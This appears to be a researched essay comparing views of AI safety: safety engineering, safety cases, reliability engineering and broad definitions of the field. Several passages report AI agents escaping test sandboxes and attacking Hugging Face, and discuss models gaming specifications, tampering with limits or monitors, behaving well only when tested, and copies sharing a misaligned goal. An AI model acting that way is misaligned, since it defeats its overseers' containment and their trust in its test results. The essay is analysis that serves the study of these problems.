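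Backup components protect well against random failures but poorly against systematic ones. The European Space Agency lost its first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 even though the rocket carried a backup guidance computer. The backup ran the same software as the main computer and had failed on the same calculation a fraction of a second earlier.

Khlaaf therefore objects when AI researchers borrow techniques from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can break and what would happen next. This method can find a weak valve, but it was never meant to find problems that arise from the design or from the way parts interact, and those are the problems she expects in AI systems. She recommends starting with broader methods, such as the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E.

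Engineering methods for ordinary software do not transfer easily to AI. Engineers build confidence in critical software by writing it under increasingly strict rules, testing it thoroughly and sometimes proving mathematically that it works as intended. These methods assume that the design determines what the software will do. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a developer can follow every rule and still not know how the model will behave.

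Khlaaf admits that nobody can yet quantify AI failures as engineers do for industrial control systems, and she leaves estimating a hazard's likelihood outside the scope of her paper. This limits her method but doesn't undermine the distinction between alignment and safety. A developer that adopted her definitions could list its model's hazards and rank them by severity, but it would have to guess their probabilities.

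### The same words in a military office

Khlaaf later moved to the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. In a 2025 paper, she and her colleague Sarah Myers West argue that the confusion has become dangerous in military use. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the established terms of safety engineering but change what those terms refer to.

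One such term is "red-teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the word for prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf and Myers West think this is closer to what engineers call stress testing, and that it can't show whether a military system is secure. They worry that an official who has to approve a targeting aid may read that it has a safety case and has been through red-teaming, and believe that it meets the usual military standards when its developer has done something much less rigorous.

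Khlaaf and Myers West also object to testing a model's general capabilities instead of its fitness for a particular job. The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. They say it took the capabilities approach and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They contrast this with a warning from the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operational use.

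Khlaaf and Myers West's deeper complaint is about who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He believed that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk and the public's representatives should decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

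Finally, they think the confusion makes it easier to dismiss safety altogether. They quote a speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things, starting with reliable power plants. As they point out, power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering. They blame the people who tied the word "safety" to alignment and to speculation about what future models might do.

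It is hard to tell how much of this the vocabulary caused. Businesses complained about safety rules long before anyone talked about AI alignment, and a defence department in a hurry might have chosen quick, general tests whatever anyone called them. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that "AI safety" proponents are using existential risk and a race with China as a pretext for faster military adoption. That may describe some companies with defence contracts, but it doesn't describe Yudkowsky, who wants the race to stop. Their argument about approval is more convincing, because "safety case" has an established meaning in defence and an official has good reason to rely on it.

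### Two replies

Alignment researchers can reply that human values include not hurting other people. An AI that acted on everybody's values would wait for a gap in the traffic and leave some antibiotics for the next town. If it harmed bystanders, that would show it wasn't aligned.

Khlaaf wrote that even if developers specify values meant to prevent harm, they still need risk assessments and oversight, because systems that meet well-intentioned specifications can still cause harm that nobody had examined. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, failed even though its engineers had good intentions.

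This is a good answer to a developer who offers a list of admirable values as proof of safety. It is less effective against value alignment as an ideal, since someone can always say that a harmful system fell short of the ideal. But anyone who defines alignment that broadly has to look for harms to find out whether a system is aligned, and hazard analysis is an established way to look. People who use "alignment" in the intent sense can't say that every harmful system is misaligned, because a system can do what its operator intends, and the operator may not care about bystanders.

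Khlaaf's driving example also leaves out the problem that worries alignment researchers most. A limit on lane changes works because the car has no tendency to get round it, but an AI agent might try to get round a limit that prevents it from finishing its task. Engineers who certify robots and drones know a mild version of this problem, which AI researchers call specification gaming. These engineers have learned to assume that a machine will follow its instructions in the most literal and inconvenient way possible, and they write its operating limits accordingly. A sufficiently capable model might go further and tamper with the limit, or behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

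An AI system's goals can therefore cause hazards, and a safety engineer would have to analyse them like any other cause. If so, Khlaaf goes too far in saying that alignment is not even a subset of safety. "The agent shall not disable its monitor" is a safety requirement by her definition, and training the agent not to try to disable it is alignment work.

She blames "silos between communities" for much of the misuse of safety techniques, and each community probably knows too little about the other's work. Engineers from older industries can underestimate how unusual it is to build a machine that may work around its own safeguards. AI researchers who recognize this sometimes conclude that they have nothing to learn from the older industries.

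David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and later left the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, described in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he called alignment essential but said the industry had failed even to define it. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of redundant safeguards found in aviation and nuclear power, so that one person's mistake would not "open a door to disaster". According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he also urged them to rely on safety experts from those industries.

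The other reply is that a general-purpose model has no fixed operating conditions to analyse. An engineer can study a lane change because cars drive on roads, but a chatbot's users may ask it for a poem, a tax return or the right dose of a medicine.

Khlaaf agrees that nobody can assess a model for every possible use, and thinks nobody should try. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She proposes that AI developers and auditors borrow the "operational design domain" from automated driving, which describes the conditions a system is designed to work in, such as a motorway in clear weather. A car that is safe there may not be safe on a city street in the snow.

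The description of the hospital's agent might name the hospital, the drugs and suppliers the agent covers, its daily spending limit and the pharmacist who reviews its orders. If the managers wanted the agent to order for a second hospital, they would need a new assessment. Khlaaf suggests describing any AI system under five headings: the application, the people involved, the ways harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the organisation's assets.

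Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 areas of application, 8 main kinds of people and 19 protected characteristics, which alone make 2,584 combinations. An assessor wouldn't write a separate report on each, but the number gives some idea of how much work it takes to assess a model sold for every purpose. Her view also implies that no developer could truthfully call a general-purpose model safe, though it could say so of a particular use.

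Assessing each use of an AI system does not address harm that happens before the system is put to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A description of the environment would have specified what the engineers had to enforce, but it could not have kept the agents inside. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the incident that sandboxing, or running a model in an isolated environment, should not be its only way to contain highly capable models.

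### Safety cases, borrowed

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument "that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Regulators of hazardous industries often require one before approving a system, and the developer has to persuade them with evidence.

The idea spread quickly to AI companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It placed this duty on the companies that make the models, not on those that build products with them. This made sense for dangers that come from the model itself, but it meant that the company writing the safety case would often know little about the context in which the model is used. OpenAI, for example, knows less about a hospital's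 storeroom than the hospital does.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI companies have used the term "safety case". In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described a target for how robust its safeguards should be, "based on a safety case". They argue that this is backwards, because society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, engineers should turn that into a target, and the safety case should then show whether the system meets it. They also criticise proposals for developers to argue that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the proposals neither define a catastrophe nor specify how small its probability must be.

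OpenAI published its own guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It attributed this difficulty to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability, which is close to Khlaaf's point that a model's design doesn't determine what it learns.

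Much of what the guidelines recommend is real safety engineering that an engineer at a chemical plant would recognise. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists unalterable records of the agents' activity, repeated attacks on OpenAI's own sandboxes, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically before it does harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that OpenAI wants staff to write down their objections before a run, senior managers to approve it, and investigators to look for the root cause when a model misbehaves.

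A training run may suit a safety case better than a chatbot does. The developer controls the computers, the network and the services that the model can reach, so it can describe the operating conditions fairly precisely. But the model changes during the run, so evidence gathered early may not apply later.

A full safety case would also need a stated limit on the risk and evidence that the run stays within it. To show with 95% confidence that its containment fails less than once in 10,000 escape attempts, the standard for SIL 4, OpenAI would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Even those would prove little if the model behaved differently in tests. The guidelines call for thresholds that would block a run, including one for models that recognise when they are in a test. But OpenAI is proposing them for itself, and its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve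 the runs. Khlaaf and Myers West object to this arrangement, in which the same company estimates the risk and decides how much of it to accept.

thezvi had a different criticism. He called the full version a good aspirational list but did not think that doing everything on it would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He distrusts lists of risks in general, presumably because a list includes only the risks that somebody has thought of. Hazard analysis has the same weakness, and Khlaaf says that finding all the hazards is a common difficulty. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident even if something stopped it. System safety engineers would probably agree, since they treat a dangerous condition as worth investigating whether or not anyone gets hurt.

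OpenAI has adopted much of the method, but without the independently set limit that gives a safety case its force. In September it said that it had not yet reached the standard. But seven weeks later, its November post listed safety cases among the new processes it had already introduced. The company may have made quick progress, or it may have started using the name for documents it already had. An official who knew the term from aviation would assume that it had made the progress.

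The November post also described alignment as one layer of protection among several. OpenAI said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depended heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. This is close to what Khlaaf asked for in 2023. But OpenAI also said alignment and system-level controls become more important as it gives more people access to a model. With wider access, a model can affect more bystanders, like the driver in the next lane, and a model that does what its user wants may do nothing to protect them.

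## The view that making AI safe is ordinary reliability engineering

Some researchers think a dangerous AI system is just a badly engineered one. They expect AI to become safe the way aircraft did, with engineers building it, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist.

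LeCun often compares AI with the jet engine. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. That July, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superalignment. LeCun replied on Twitter that nobody could solve alignment to a deadline, just as no single discovery had made jets or cars safe. "Engineering-for-reliability", he wrote, "is always a process of continuous & iterative refinement."

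LeCun explained the comparison in a TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He said people like Yudkowsky imagine somebody switching on a superintelligent system that is slightly wrong and losing control of it at once. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people on board without testing it. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

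LeCun told TIME that engineers had not even begun to solve the safety problem, because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. He has since left Meta to lead a new company, AMI Labs, but his view has changed little. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in every domain. He thought this would take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that people would still be in charge of the machines.

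By October 2026, several AI companies had reported agents that broke out of their test environments. Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) interviewed Yann LeCun about these incidents, and he blamed leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). This claim goes further than his original comparison, which was with a technology that took decades and many deaths to become safe.

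### Specifications and small jobs first

A person can hold this view and still worry about extinction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI counts himself among "the x-risk people", although he says most of them would reject his view of how to prevent a catastrophe. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields would be enough, and that rejecting them wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later he called for a written specification of what AI should do, with hundreds of pages setting out particular behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

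Barak makes a similar argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. He points out that countries govern themselves with hundreds of thousands of pages of laws and regulations, and have courts to settle the contradictions. He wants AI systems to comply with their specifications to as many "nines" as the job requires, where three nines means 99.9% of the time. He says nobody knows how to do this yet.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most developed version of the view. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They argue that organisations do not hand important decisions to untested machines. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic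 laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone puts such a machine in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Developers could move them onto harder roads only as the cars proved reliable on easier ones, so the process took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably the "capability-reliability gap", and expect it to slow AI down in most important jobs. Engineers can also borrow controls from older fields. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a threshold, and the rule of "least privilege" gives it access only to what its task requires.

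Narayanan and Kapoor accept that misalignment exists. They define it as an AI acting against the intent of its developer or user, which is a failure of intent alignment. But they think the main defences lie outside the model, for instance in better cybersecurity, and they call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

One of their own examples shows how the process can go wrong. Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the tool to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals were already using this one on patients when outsiders found the fault.

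Stuart Russell once remarked that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. LeCun's side can take this as support for the view that behaving safely is part of what "working AI" means, which would make a separate field of AI safety as odd as a separate field of bridges that stay up. But Russell was describing what he wanted AI research to become. Civil engineers can leave the words out because they know how to calculate whether a bridge will stand. If AI researchers dropped the word "safety" before they could do the equivalent, the only effect would be to remove a reminder of the problem.

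### What reliability engineers do

Steven Byrnes describes the practice in his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, which is largely a reply to Achiam. Byrnes has worked full-time on alignment since 2021, and spent the previous six years as a physicist at an engineering firm. He did early design work there, but his colleagues built systems including guidance for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

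Reliability engineers begin with an exact specification. A sensor, for example, must report a given quantity at a set interval in milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. They also specify the conditions it must work in, including temperature, vibration and sabotage. Then they build a model that predicts the whole system's performance from the tolerances of its parts. The model allows for broken parts, so it usually shows where the design needs backups, safety margins or regular inspections.

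The next step is testing. Byrnes's colleagues designed their tests to produce lots of data they could compare with the model's predictions, not just a pass or fail. If a bracket survives the vibration test but bends twice as far as the model predicted, the engineers have misunderstood something and need to find out what before it causes a failure.

Reliability engineers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence applies only to the system it came from, so if the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, engineers have to retest whatever the change affects.

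Pan and colleagues define failure broadly, to include reaching a correct answer by unsound reasoning or taking an action nobody authorised. They count it as a success when an AI system notices that it lacks the information to answer and passes the question to a person. They also treat the recent escapes from test environments as reliability failures, and fault both the agents' conduct and the companies' oversight.

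Defined this broadly, reliability includes much of what other people call alignment. The hospital agent that filled the storeroom with expired drugs would fail a specification that covered waste and the budget as well as empty shelves. If engineers could write down everything they wanted, which Byrnes doubts, a misaligned system would be one that failed its specification.

### Long tasks and copies that fail together

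If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. Small differences in p matter a great deal in long tasks.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability lets the system attempt a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. LeCun has used this formula to argue against today's language models. In his argument, e is the chance that any one piece of generated text leaves the set of correct answers, so an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He says training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem.

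The formula assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail, which is often untrue. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but a check catches nine out of ten mistakes and the agent redoes those steps. The error rate per step drops to about 0.11%, and a task of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. If the check catches only half the mistakes, the task succeeds about 60% of the time.

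A hospital might use a second agent as the check. If each agent gets 1% of orders wrong, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 of the orders, or 0.01%. Suppose instead that a tenth of each agent's mistakes have a cause that affects both. These shared mistakes affect 0.1% of orders. Each agent's other mistakes, on 0.9% of orders, coincide on 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the rate for independent mistakes. A third agent with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared 0.1% would remain.

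Copies of one AI model learned the same things from the same data, so if one copy confuses two drug names, the others probably will too. They may also read the same outdated catalogue, or the same web page on which an attacker has hidden instructions. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on one model tended strongly to fail together, and they warn engineers against simply multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. The backup computer on the Ariane 5 rocket was useless because it had the same software fault as the main one. Models from different companies probably share fewer failures, though their developers train them on much of the same text.

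This matters most when alignment fails. If training gives a model a goal its developer didn't intend, every copy has that goal. The shared fraction of failures could then be close to 100%, and the second agent might approve the first one's bad orders every time.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how reliable AI agents are. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks, such as looking things up on the web and working with files. The second simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

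Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed details such as date formats, and made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work. They then calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety here meant only how often an agent broke the rules and how much harm that did.

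They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure was designed to exclude ability. Suppose two agents both succeed 90% of the time. One always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. The other has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any task, so it solves a given task five times in a row only 59% of the time. A manager could avoid giving the first agent the task it fails, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

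Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and almost not at all on the GAIA benchmark. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when given the same request in different words. Newer models were better at judging how likely they were to succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and a few of the latest were worse.

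Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim, and the airline set has only 26 tasks, so a single task can change its score by almost four percentage points. The team also used only one software setup for each set and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster, but safety was one of the things that improved, and the most capable models broke the fewest rules. The findings are therefore better evidence that a capability-reliability gap exists than of its exact size.

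Rabanser and colleagues left value alignment out of their study and warned that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". Kapoor and Narayanan, the leading defenders of the normal-technology view, co-wrote the study, so they do not think a good reliability score proves alignment.

### A machine that founds companies

Byrnes's main objection is that nobody can write the specification. His example is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) told to make 250 billion dollars, as Jeff Bezos did, by founding and running an innovative company. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed. An AGI in his place would be valuable because its owner wouldn't have to tell it what to do. It would do tasks that people can't yet imagine, using methods nobody has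 invented, too fast for anyone to check.

Several commenters on Byrnes's essay suggested specifying what the machine must not do. One pointed out that the law already forbids the human Bezos to do certain things. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who distinguishes safety from reliability. Engineers who use her methods specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to those outcomes. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers make sure that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm, and they needn't describe everything else it does.

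Byrnes had anticipated the argument about the law. He wrote that an AGI that obeys only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the list could have a single entry, "Don't do bad things", but he argued that nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably obeys that either. Barak proposes a compromise in which an AI follows the specification exactly where it is clear and otherwise does what ordinary people would find reasonable. This makes a long specification worth writing, since it leaves less to interpretation. But Byrnes's problem remains wherever the AI has to judge what is reasonable.

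Byrnes has made a similar objection to LeCun, who told TIME that he would make AI safe by hard-wiring its objectives so that it could not produce anything that broke its guardrails. LeCun thought designing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun's published design could lead to controllable and kind AI only if somebody solved a hard technical problem with its "Intrinsic Cost" module, which contains the built-in objectives. So although LeCun calls safety an engineering matter, his plan depends on giving a machine the right goals, which is what most people mean by alignment.

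Byrnes's other objection concerns testing. One commenter suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to engineering a car on a warm, dry, indoor track. The car might be 99.99% reliable there, but at high speed in cold rain it might be 10% reliable or not reliable at all. He accused the commenter of treating reliability and robustness as synonyms. He was willing to believe that developers could make language models very reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but he said that despite years of work, nobody had built one that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

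Suppose 1% of the situations an agent meets are unlike anything in its tests. It succeeds 99.99% of the time in familiar situations and 10% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Its overall failure rate is about 0.91%, of which unfamiliar situations account for 0.90 percentage points. Raising its success rate in familiar situations to 99.999% would lower the overall failure rate only to about 0.90%.

The Princeton study uses these words differently, which makes the disagreement harder to follow. Rabanser and colleagues count robustness as one part of reliability, and they measure it with reworded requests and renamed data fields. Most agents scored near the maximum on the renamed fields. Someone could truthfully call such an agent "robust" without testing anything like the change that worries Byrnes.

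Byrnes nevertheless thinks Achiam is partly right. Byrnes's colleagues could not test their instrument in the sun's atmosphere, but it worked the first time because they understood it well enough to predict how it would behave there. Nobody could rehearse an AGI's first real chance to take power either. He therefore calls the engineers' practices "the bare minimum" for making the task very difficult instead of hopeless. He supposes that the specification would have to describe the AGI's motives, and says he doesn't know how to write it. He blames the people who worry about extinction less than he blames OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks have neither the culture nor the time for such work.

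Other commenters were more hopeful about the methods engineers already have. One noted that the electricity and computing power an AGI needs are easy to measure, and proposed a simple switch, not connected to any network, that would shut down its data centre. This would help if somebody noticed the problem while the AGI was still running only in that data centre. Another imagined a data centre full of AIs, 99.9% of them aligned, and thought people could build a trustworthy whole from imperfect parts, as they do with institutions. That requires the AIs to fail independently, and copies of one model may not. A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems warned that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more and slows everything down, so companies that make these improvements may lose to those that don't.

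### Failures small enough to learn from

LeCun and Byrnes both respect reliability engineering, but LeCun stresses correcting a design after it fails, while Byrnes stresses understanding it before anyone depends on it. Which matters more for AI depends on whether its failures will stay small enough for people to learn from them.

Aviation shows how well learning from failure can work. Barak says about one in 16 million commercial flights now has a fatal accident. Deaths per kilometre travelled fell by a factor of roughly 100 over 50 years, halving every seven or eight years. Every crash was a catastrophe for the people on board, but investigators could still find the cause and manufacturers could fix the other aircraft. Barak thinks there will be much less than 50 years to make AI safe, and AI also has many more ways to fail.

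LeCun has written that there will be mistakes with AI, as when early jetliners lost their wings, but that people would have to design an existential threat on purpose. In Seoul he said that AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so no machine will suddenly be able to rule humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a bad system's faults to show up in some minor job first.

Byrnes thinks gradual progress doesn't help. If someone fears that a nuclear weapon of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, he writes, it is no use testing one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. The smaller tests would all go well, and the first to go badly would ignite the atmosphere. The tests could help if physicists used them to measure how close they were to ignition, but that takes the kind of understanding he says AI researchers lack. A model that behaves well only while it is weak, or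 when it detects that it is being tested, could also get through a series of minor jobs without showing any sign of the problem.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to each side. The companies could investigate them, even when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so these failures were small enough to learn from. If LeCun is right that leaky sandboxes were to blame, engineers can build better ones. But a sandbox is meant to keep failures small, and these leaked while the developers were relying on them.

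The two sides would probably recommend much the same tests, spending limits and human checks for a hospital's ordering agent. They differ over what to do about far more capable systems that nobody yet understands. LeCun argued in Seoul against slowing AI development. A commenter on Byrnes's essay wrote that the field had about five years to learn to do this work properly or pause AI until it could, and that otherwise people would soon be playing Russian roulette with the species.

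## The view that AI safety should cover every harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. The hospital agent that bought up a region's antibiotics was aligned with its managers, because it did what they wanted, and reliable, because it never broke down. Research on preventing such purchases would still count as AI safety under this definition.

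Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, not a property of machines, so their definition won't help an official decide whether a targeting aid is safe enough to buy. Journals, funders and politicians would use it to decide which projects and experts count as AI safety. The two think a field's boundaries matter because those boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them get a say in public policy.

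Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is wider than most. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote only about accidents, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) still limits safety to avoiding unintended harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include intended harm, so AI safety covers work to stop terrorists from using a model, or to stop a lender from building an agent that sells people loans they can't repay. It also covers work to prevent harm that happens before anyone uses a model, such as harm to the workers who process its training data.

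### What researchers say and what they do

Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the definition if they saw it, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think those researchers often act as if it were false. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are applying, and its operative concept, which governs how they apply the word in particular cases. For example, a chess club might say it is open to anyone who loves chess, yet admit only its members' friends. Its manifest concept of a suitable member is someone who loves chess, but its operative concept is a friend of a current member.

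Harding and Kirk-Giannini think people narrow AI safety in practice in two ways. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. They quote a 2024 study of the AI safety community, which found its members generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". They also quote Wikipedia, which defines the field by harmful consequences in general but adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. Under the Engineering Conception, work counts as AI safety only if it applies the methods of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see signs of this conception in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that a system safety approach would bring ethics and safety researchers together.

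Most of this evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which are better evidence of how people describe their field (the manifest concept) than of what governs their practice (the operative concept). The papers that conferences reject and the applications that funders turn down would be better evidence of the operative concept. One of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples is also doubtful. The researcher Richard Ngo introduced "AGI safety" as a concern with machines much more intelligent than people. They read this as another name for the whole field, but he may have meant only a part of it.

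Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, instead reviewed published research, mainly peer-reviewed papers, and found a great deal of work on immediate problems, such as noisy data and attacks that trick a model. This suggests that researchers' practice is broader than their slogans, which is nearly the opposite of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini say. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", so they probably included papers by many engineers who would never call themselves AI safety researchers. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. People who write for the journals may have different operative concepts from people who write on the forums.

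Even so, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want a broad conception of AI safety. They argue that tying the term to existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

### Choosing a concept for its effects

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a method called conceptual engineering, in which they ask what purposes a concept should serve and then choose the concept that serves them best. Feminist philosophers have used a version of it to rethink categories such as gender. The method avoids the kind of argument Christiano and Wei Dai had about "alignment", which was partly about who had used the word first. If the method is sound, showing that people have usually meant something else by "AI safety" isn't enough to refute the Safety Conception.

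They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the research programmes everybody already counts as AI safety belong to one field, and that helps to reduce the harm AI causes.

On the first, they note that those programmes seem to have little in common. A philosopher may ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, while an engineer builds a filter that detects unusual inputs. Both are trying to prevent harm from AI, so the Safety Conception can explain why they share a field. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosopher's work, and the Catastrophic Conception leaves out much of the engineer's, because most technical research consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe.

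Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow concept of AI safety hides the causes that different harms share. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its developers trained it on text containing such things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that any concept narrower than theirs would lose some of these connections, while a wider one would include projects that don't aim to reduce harm and so have nothing to unite them.

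On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects to fund and experts to consult purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. They expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two would automatically pass over some useful projects and experts.

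They also think the Catastrophic Conception encourages gatekeeping. Two teams might run much the same experiment on a current model, but only one might claim that its results will apply to more powerful systems. That team will usually be the one that already cares about catastrophes, and only its paper will count as AI safety. Companies might also exploit the narrow meaning by talking about future dangers while resisting effective regulation now.

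The conclusion of the comparison between the three communities is almost true by definition. Projects that deal with catastrophes are a subset of all projects that reduce harm from AI, so the best project overall can be expected to prevent at least as much harm as the best one that deals with catastrophes. But the Safety Conception only determines which projects count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini must also assume that the community will rank those projects well. A community could accept the Safety Conception and then divide its budget equally among kinds of harm, or fund whatever is easiest to measure.

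Ranking the projects would be very hard. Suppose a funder can pay either for an audit that would prevent 2,000 unfair job rejections or for a study of deception that would slightly lower the chance of human extinction. If the study lowers that chance by one in a million, it saves 8,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people in expectation, not counting future generations. If it lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves 8. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, and the funder would still have to weigh deaths against job rejections.

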